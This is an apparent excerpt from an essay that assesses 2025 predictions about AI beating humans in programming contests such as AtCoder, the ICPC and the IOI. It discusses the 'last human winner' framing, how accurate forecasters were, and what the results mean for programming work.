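| First at the ICPC World Finals | September 2025 | more than three months early |
| First in a regular AtCoder heuristic contest | 14 December 2025 | 17 days early |
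| First in both divisions at the AtCoder finals | July 2026 | more than six months late |
| Above every contestant at the IOI | August 2026 | more than seven months late |
| Highest Codeforces rating | not established | cannot be judged |

Weil's prediction came true on a fair reading. Weil mentioned a benchmark but didn't say that AI had to beat every person on every benchmark, and The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI's system outperformed every human team at the ICPC. The best human team solved eleven of the twelve problems.

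Altman's prediction is harder to defend because "number one" means nobody is ahead. The ICPC is open only to university teams, so it excludes veterans like Dębiak, who was 42. In September 2025 the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge put GPT-5 at the level of the best humans on Codeforces but behind at least a few dozen of them. OpenAI's unreleased models may have been stronger. Sakana AI's December win doesn't support his prediction much either, because its agent used Google's models as well as OpenAI's and ranked only 66th on its usual results.

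The AtCoder finals take place once a year, so AI may have become good enough to win well before the date of its first win there. OpenAI's system might have won a Heuristic final months before July 2026 if AtCoder had held one. In the Algorithm division, AI does seem to have become good enough only after Altman's deadline. Borys Minaiev said that six months earlier, OpenAI's systems would have failed on most of the 2026 problems, which suggests that they weren't yet good enough in about January, just after the deadline. A system that solved only the two easiest problems would have scored 1,800 points, less than half the best human's total.

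The 2025 match nearly gave Altman an early success to point to. OpenAI's model retook the lead in the eighth hour, according to the newsletter The Deep View, and Dębiak submitted his last improvement with 46 minutes left.

### The "last human winner"

It's unclear who first called Dębiak the last human winner. In his own post on 16 July, he said only that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". Two days later, Ars Technica suggested in an article quoted on Slashdot that beating an advanced AI model in such a contest might soon be impossible. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) said that the Polish programmer "might be the last human winner". When the Guardian asked Dębiak whether this could be true, he answered, "That's probable."

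The wording had changed over time. Dębiak's "for now" meant the human lead was temporary, and Ars Technica wrote about beating an AI. "Last human winner" could also mean that no person would ever win the championship again, a different claim that turned out to be false.

AtCoder kept the human championship separate from the match against the AI. It announced the 2026 finals as a contest to "crown the world champion of AtCoder players" and offered the ordinary first prize whether or not the winner beat OpenAI. The extra award went only to someone who "defeats the AI and achieves first place". Listing both conditions suggests that the AI did not count in the official ranking, because otherwise anyone who came first would already have beaten it.

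AtCoder later treated the 2025 results the same way. Although terry_u16 finished behind both Dębiak and OpenAI's model, AtCoder's finalist profiles, *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026), list the result as "Runner-up at AWTF2025". By this convention, the best human in each division in 2026 is a champion, including tour1st, whom The Decoder lists as runner-up to the AI in the Algorithm division. Dębiak was therefore not the last human to win the title, because someone else won it the next year.

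If the phrase means the last person to finish ahead of an AI entrant in the Heuristic final, it has been correct so far, though there has been only one later match. A finalist in 2027 or later could still prove it wrong, but Dębiak's estimate that people were days behind the AI in 2026 makes that unlikely under the current format.

The broadest version of the forecast, that nobody would again beat AI in a top programming contest, proved wrong within weeks. At the IOI that summer, OpenAI's system came sixth, behind five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). It had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the human participants.

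People kept the top score at the IOI for another year. Ficek and colleagues believe that in August 2026 their Nvidia system became the first AI to outscore the best human on an IOI problem set.

After the July 2026 finals, Understanding AI applied the "last" label to that event instead, writing that people had probably just had their last "realistic shot" at beating top AI models in a programming contest. The prediction has no deadline, and the IOI a few weeks later provides some evidence against it. The Nvidia system won there, but the weakest of its later runs would have lost to the best pupil, so at least one person still had a chance against a strong system, though perhaps not against the strongest.

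Dębiak's predictions were more accurate than the headlines. His "for now" lasted a year at most, though he had set no deadline, so the prediction could hardly have been proved wrong quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that he also said after his win that it was easy to imagine a different problem on which AI would win and leave humans far behind. That happened at the next final, and in July 2026 his verdict was "completely demolished".

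### Did forecasters expect too little?

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

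Weil allowed about nine and a half months for his forecast to come true, from mid-March to the end of December 2025. The ICPC win took six months, so by that standard he was too cautious. The wins at the AtCoder finals took about sixteen months, 1.7 times as long as he allowed, which is well within Todd's range of one to three times. Altman set the same deadline at about the same time, so the result is much the same for him.

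Minaiev forecast an easy perfect score in the 2026 Algorithm final. Like other company insiders, he was right about the result but too optimistic about the time it would take.

Todd's clearest evidence about outsiders comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems. In August 2025, just after Dębiak's win, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of the experts, superforecasters and members of the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

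Todd gives two reasons for the mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. When progress is steady in proportional terms, a score that has just risen from 2% to 4% next rises to 8%, rather than 6%, and keeps doubling until it approaches the maximum.

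The second mistake is also easy to make with contest results. OpenAI's system placed at the 49th percentile at the IOI in 2024 and at the 98th a year later. The first result alone gave little reason to expect the second so soon.

The headlines about a last human winner were right that AI would soon win this event, but the boldest overestimated AI, since pupils were still beating OpenAI's system weeks later. The headlines therefore aren't a clear example of people expecting too little from AI. Their writers had just watched an AI nearly win, whereas members of Todd's panel had to give a number for a test that AI was still mostly failing. Most of the headlines also said "may" or "might" and gave no date, which made them much harder to prove wrong than a percentage with a deadline.

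### What the wins mean for programming work

Understanding AI wrote in the subtitle of its report on the 2026 result that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet". Who wins the contest is a separate question from whether programmers are obsolete, because a contest problem comes with a complete description and an automatic way to score every answer. In ordinary software work, a programmer often has to find out what users need, fit new code into a large existing system and live with the consequences of a bad decision for years, and AtCoder tests almost none of this.

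OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the 2025 work on reasoning models, likewise said that competitions were "not really an end goal" but a way to measure progress, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*.

OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI with a group of general-purpose models, none of them trained specially for the contest. The strongest had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and entered the IOI unchanged. Skill that carries over from mathematics to programming without extra training is likely to be useful outside contests as well.

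AtCoder's heuristic problems also resemble some paid work, even though they are framed as puzzles about things like apples and robots. Sakana AI says they are related to industrial tasks such as planning deliveries and scheduling factory production. An AI beating programmers at these problems is fairly direct evidence that much of the job of writing such optimizers can be automated, but weaker evidence about jobs like maintaining a bank's payment system.

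Scores on tests based on everyday programming had also been rising quickly. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix reported problems in real software, AI solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by The Deep View. Even in these tasks, someone has already noticed and described the problem before the model starts.

Some forecasts from early 2025 were about work rather than contests, so the AtCoder results can't settle them. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that AI was three to six months from writing 90% of code and might be writing essentially all of it within a year, Outlook Business reported. Judging this forecast requires knowing whose code counts and how much of it AI wrote. Even if the 90% figure were right, it would not measure how much of programmers' work AI had taken over, because they do more than write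 code. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment in the wider economy by now.

Dębiak similarly told PAP that even if AI eventually writes all the code, people will still have to define what to build and what it should do, 홍 reports. He thinks people are good at recognizing promising approaches and seeing untested ideas through, and he would rather they focus on using AI wisely than on trying to stop it. His point about defining what to build is stronger than his point about recognizing promising approaches, because that second skill also wins heuristic contests, and by July 2026 an AI was doing that better than twelve of the best people in the world. Deciding what is worth building is a different skill, though it may take far fewer people than writing the code did.
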